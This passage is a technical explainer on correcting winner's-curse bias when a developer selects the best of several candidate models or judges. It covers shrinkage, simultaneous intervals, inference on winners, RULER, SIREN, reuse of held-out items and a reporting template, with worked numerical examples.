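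Cross-fitting uses every item in a fixed set for both selection and scoring. The developer selects on one half of the items and scores the winner on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Berman and colleagues found that this had the least bias when the options were nearly equal, though its intervals could be too narrow in small samples. If the two halves produce different winners, the average is not the score of either one. It also describes candidates chosen with half the data, which in the example are 0.12 points worse than a candidate chosen with all of it.

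### Shrinkage towards the pool average

Shrinkage treats part of the winner's lead over the pool as luck and removes it:

estimate = pool average + w × (measured score − pool average)

w = S² / (S² + N²)

As before, S is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and N is the standard deviation of each candidate's own measurement error. The developer can estimate S² by subtracting N² from the variance of the measured scores.

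Suppose the winner of the running example scores 77.0% on 1,000 shared items and the pool average is 71.5%. S² is 8.25 and N² is 0.75, both in squared points, so w is 0.92 and the estimate of the winner's true score is 76.5%. The calculation requires no further evaluation, but it doesn't remove the shared error.

The corrected score depends on which candidates are in the pool. If the developer had tested only A to E, the pool average would be about 74% and S² about 2. The same measured score of 77.0% would then shrink to 76.2%, a correction of 0.8 points instead of 0.5. With ten candidates, the estimate of S² also has a typical error of almost half its value.

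The formula assumes true scores follow a normal distribution. A pool of one excellent candidate and nine mediocre ones violates this assumption, and Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage then pulls the excellent one down too far. Andrews and colleagues tested intervals based on a normal distribution in simulations of neighbourhood data from 50 American regions. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region. Shrinkage is a reasonable way to improve a point estimate, but a developer shouldn't rely on it for the interval.

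### Simultaneous intervals

A developer can instead calculate an interval for every candidate, making the intervals wide enough that they all contain their candidates' true scores with at least 95% probability. The winner's interval then contains its true score with at least that probability, whichever candidate wins. With k candidates, each interval is given an error probability of 0.05/k.

With ten candidates, simultaneous intervals extend 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. On 2,200 items, this widens the winner's interval from ±1.8 to ±2.6 points. Holding out half of the items would give a slightly narrower interval of ±2.5 points, but would leave only the other half for selecting the winner. Simultaneous intervals are therefore the better choice in this example for a developer who has already labelled every item. With 100 candidates, the multiplier rises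 only to 3.48.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, build such intervals from exact binomial probabilities. The intervals need no normal approximation and allow any correlation between candidates on an item. The researchers tested eight language models on 300 science questions and found that at least one model was right 9.7 percentage points more often than the best single model. The ordinary interval for this gap was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the interval that allowed for the selection was 1.6 to 18.1 points.

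The method does not correct the score itself, and the developer has to count every candidate, including discarded checkpoints and earlier wordings of a judge's instructions. The intervals also stay wide when the winner is far ahead and luck has barely affected its score.

### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues developed a method that corrects the score of a narrow winner more than that of a clear one. In the simplest case, where candidates have separate items, the method works as follows:

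1. Assume a true score for the winner, and draw the normal curve of the scores it could have measured.
2. Cut off the part of the curve below the runner-up's score, because with such a score the candidate wouldn't have won.
3. Take as the estimate the true score for which the actual measured score falls in the middle of what is left of the curve.
4. Include in the interval every true score for which the measured score is not in the outer 2.5% on either side.

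The resulting estimate is median-unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the winner measures 77.0% on 1,000 separate items, with a standard error of 1.35 points, and the runner-up measures 76.5%:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.0% | 74.4% to 79.6% |
| Simultaneous, ten candidates | – | 73.2% to 80.8% |
| Conditional (the steps above) | 74.8% | 63.4% to 79.3% |
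| Hybrid | 74.8% | 72.3% to 79.4% |

If the runner-up had measured 75.0% instead, the conditional estimate would be 76.9% and the interval about 73% to 80%, close to the uncorrected result. Testing the candidates on the same items also reduces the correction. When their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a lead of 0.5 points has the same effect as a lead of 1.25 points on separate items, and the estimate rises from 74.8% to 76.5%.

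The conditional interval becomes extremely wide when the top two scores are close, because a very low true score is then hard to rule out. The hybrid method limits this width by restricting the winner's true score to values inside a wide interval. It uses a small part of the allowed error, such as 0.5% out of 5%, to construct these wide intervals simultaneously for all candidates. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default. In their neighbourhood data, the average interval was 1.1 points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional method.

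The conditional method has the stronger guarantee. Among all the tests that candidate C wins, 95% of the method's intervals contain C's true score. The hybrid method guarantees 95% only across all tests, whichever candidate wins. Its intervals could contain the true score slightly more often than that when A wins and much less often in the rare tests that C wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) explains that this weaker guarantee can't support a claim about one particular winner. The hybrid is enough for a developer who wants to know how far to trust a selection procedure's scores in general.

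Both methods assume roughly normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, which is reasonable for accuracy on a thousand items. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid interval is always wider than the uncorrected one, even for an obvious winner, because part of the allowed error rate is reserved for the simultaneous intervals. The extra width is small, and in the simulations of *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) the hybrid was narrower on average than a competing method in every setting. A developer who needs only a lower limit can use that part of the error rate for lower limits alone, as *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) does.

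A correction can also show whether the winner's curse explains a disappointing result. The San Jose site, one of the 13 job-training sites, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US government tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, earnings fell by $1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the uncorrected estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections hardly changed its estimate, so the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure.

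### RULER

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias by replaying the selection on the developer's own data. Their method, RULER, needs a table that shows how each of the candidates did on each of the N items:

1. Choose a smaller number of items, m = N^0.9. For 1,000 items, m is 501.
2. Draw m items at random from the table, allowing repeats, and find the candidate with the highest score on them.
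3. Subtract that candidate's score on all N items from its score on the m items. The difference is its luck in this draw.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because luck is larger on m items than on N, and subtract the result from the winner's measured score.

The usual bootstrap draws N items each time. It works badly when candidates are nearly tied, because it treats the small gaps in their measured scores as real. With fewer items, random variation outweighs those gaps, so nearly tied candidates each win in some of the draws, as they would on fresh data. Keeping all the candidates' scores on each drawn item together preserves the correlations between candidates without needing a formula for them.

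The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. RULER records how often each model takes each rank and gives the model a range that contains at least 80% of its ranks. Working down the list, it puts models in the same tier as long as their ranges all share at least one rank.

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 language model benchmarks. It corrected the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. The largest correction was on an instruction-following test with only 50 items. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, which RULER lowered to 78.3%. The top tier held 13 of the 173 systems, or 24 when using ranges that contain 95% of the ranks. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than the 0.9-point correction.

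To check the method, the team split each benchmark in half 200 times, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because no correction can remove the ordinary noise of a 500-item test.

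The method assumes that the items are independent draws from one source and that the set of candidates is fixed. The proof also assumes that the candidates fall into groups of exactly equal models, with clear gaps between groups. Real candidates don't fall into such groups, and the correction can then be too large. With two models 10 points apart, the true bias was 0.008 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points.

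The exponent of 0.9 isn't derived from theory. In simulations it came within 8% of the most accurate choice, except when all candidates were tied, in which case smaller exponents did better. RULER also can't correct for versions that a publisher tested privately, because their results are missing from the table. Its intervals are for ranks, so a developer who wants an interval for the score still needs one of the other methods.

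### SIREN and the score of a procedure

The methods so far estimate the true score of the candidate that won. A developer may instead want to evaluate the whole procedure of searching for candidates and choosing among them. In the running example, a developer who selects on 1,100 shared items picks A about 79% of the time, B 19% and C most of the rest. The chosen model's true score is 76% if A wins, 75% if B wins and 74% if C wins. The procedure's score is the average over these outcomes, weighted by how often each model wins, which is 75.8%.

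The procedure's score is useful for comparing two ways of tuning a judge's instructions, or for deciding how much to spend on tuning. A developer about to train a policy with the chosen model needs that model's own score.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN for the first purpose. SIREN runs after the search has fixed the candidates, on items the search didn't use. It randomly splits these items in half ten times. For each split, it gives each candidate a weight that increases with its score on one half, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. It averages the ten results and computes an interval by randomly reweighting the items, without rerunning the search.

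The method estimates something narrower than the stated goal. Its guarantee treats the list of candidates as fixed, so it leaves out how much the result would vary if the search ran again. The method also weights candidates as if the developer picked one at random, with better ones more likely. The weights are proportional to exp(score/τ), and the main experiments use τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1. In the running example, that gives A a weight of 10.5% and J 9.6%, so the result would be 71.6%, almost exactly the pool average. With τ = 0.01, it would be about 75.4%. A small τ or another method would better suit a developer who intends to use the top candidate.

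The weights are smooth because picking the top scorer in each split can give less reliable intervals when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation of this case, those intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version.

Zhang and colleagues tuned instructions for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's uncorrected score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is calculated with SIREN's weights, so the uncorrected score is higher partly because the top candidate really is better than a weighted average of all the candidates.

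### Using the same held-out items again

Held-out items give an unbiased score only the first time they are used. If the developer sees a disappointing result, trains new candidates and tests them on the same items, those items become selection items. In the loops Hu and Tang studied, scoring the first and last versions on 64 items the loop had never used removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

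The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, lets a developer reuse held-out items by limiting what each test reveals. The organiser sets a step, such as 1 point, and publishes a new best score only when a submission beats the old one by more than the step. Otherwise, the participant sees the old score again. With a 1-point step, the published score can rise at most six times between 70% and 76%, however many submissions arrive, so participants learn too little about the items to exploit them.

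For k submissions and n items, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions has little effect on the guarantee, but the cube root makes it weak for small test sets. Leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives an error bound of about 23 points for 100 submissions on 1,000 items, and about 5 points on 100,000 items. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and improvements smaller than the step don't change the reported score.

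The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and five co-authors, gives the developer access to the held-out items only through a program. The program compares a candidate's score on the selection items with its score on the held-out items. If the scores are close, it returns the selection score, and the developer learns almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget of such answers. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out items.

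The held-out set needs to grow only slowly with the total number of questions, but much faster with the number of noisy answers. The developer also gives up exact scores and is not allowed to look at the held-out items or the errors on them.

Either method makes sense for a public leaderboard or an automated search with thousands of tests. A developer who compares ten candidates a few times a year would do better to leave the held-out items unused until the final choice, and to spend another $5,500 on 1,100 new items before the next comparison.

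### Testing an update to the selected model

A developer can safely reuse the selection items in one case, when testing whether further training has improved the winning candidate. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that a test on these items then keeps its error guarantee.

The measured gain is the update's score minus A's score. The winner's curse has probably made A's score on these items too high, which makes the measured gain too low. If A's score is 0.4 points too high and the update's score has no such bias, a true gain of 2 points will look like 1.6 on average. The bias makes any update less likely to pass, whether it is good or bad.

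The test is a one-sided McNemar's test. The proof works item by item, because a bias in the right direction on average would not be enough for a guarantee. If the update is no better than A, each discordant item (one that only one of the two models gets right) has at most a 50% chance of favouring the update. Given that A won the selection, A is more likely to be the model that got the item right, which lowers the update's chance further. The probability of accepting an update that is no better than A therefore stays below 5%, however strongly the candidates' results are correlated.

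The guarantee has several conditions:

- The developer must fix the training data, settings and random seed of each candidate's possible update before seeing the selection results. Only the winner's update has to be trained.
- The items must be independent draws from one source.
- The candidate with the highest score must have won, with a rule for ties set in advance.
- The guarantee covers one update. Over a series of updates, the errors can add up.

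The first condition is the easiest to break. If a developer reads A's mistakes on the selection items and trains the update to fix them, that training adds its own upward bias to the update's score on those items. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee then fails.

Reusing the old items saves money because they are already labeled and A's results on them already exist. If an update is 2 points better than A, and luck did not inflate A's score on the old items, then on 1,000 old and 1,000 new items the update would typically get about 170 right that A got wrong and about 130 wrong that A got right. The p-value would be 1.2%. On the new items alone, the counts would be 85 and 65 and the p-value 6%, so the update would fail the test.

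In experiments with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, reuse understated the gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average. The benefit of the extra data can still outweigh this bias. In an older set of 112 updates that all turned out to be improvements, a test that reused items accepted 99, while a test on fresh items with the same budget of new model runs accepted 86. In two experiments planned in advance, neither test clearly led to more accurate models. The case for reuse is therefore strongest when gains are modest and labels are expensive.

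Passing the test shows only that the update is better than A. The update's own score on those items may again be too high.

### A reporting template

A reader can judge a selected model's score only if the developer also reports how the selection took place. For the running example, with A as the winner, the report could look like this:

- **Candidates tried:** ten, including every checkpoint, seed and wording of instructions that the developer scored and discarded.
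- **Selection items:** 2,200 shared items from the planned training prompts, with answers written by the starting policy. People labelled the 880 items on which the candidates disagreed.
- **Selection rule:** highest accuracy among the candidates that met the minimum safety score, with δ = 2 points and α = 5%, all fixed before testing.
- **Held-out score:** 836 of 1,100 items correct, or 76.0%, with a 95% interval from 73.5% to 78.5%. The held-out items share no prompts with the selection items.
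- **Earlier use of the held-out items:** none. Otherwise, the number of times the developer looked at results on them and what changed afterwards.
- **Safety score:** the number of items, the pass mark and the winner's result, with an interval that allows for the number of candidates tested.
- **Not measured:** systematic errors in the labels, accuracy on prompts from other sources, and how well the reward model scores the policy's answers once training has changed them.
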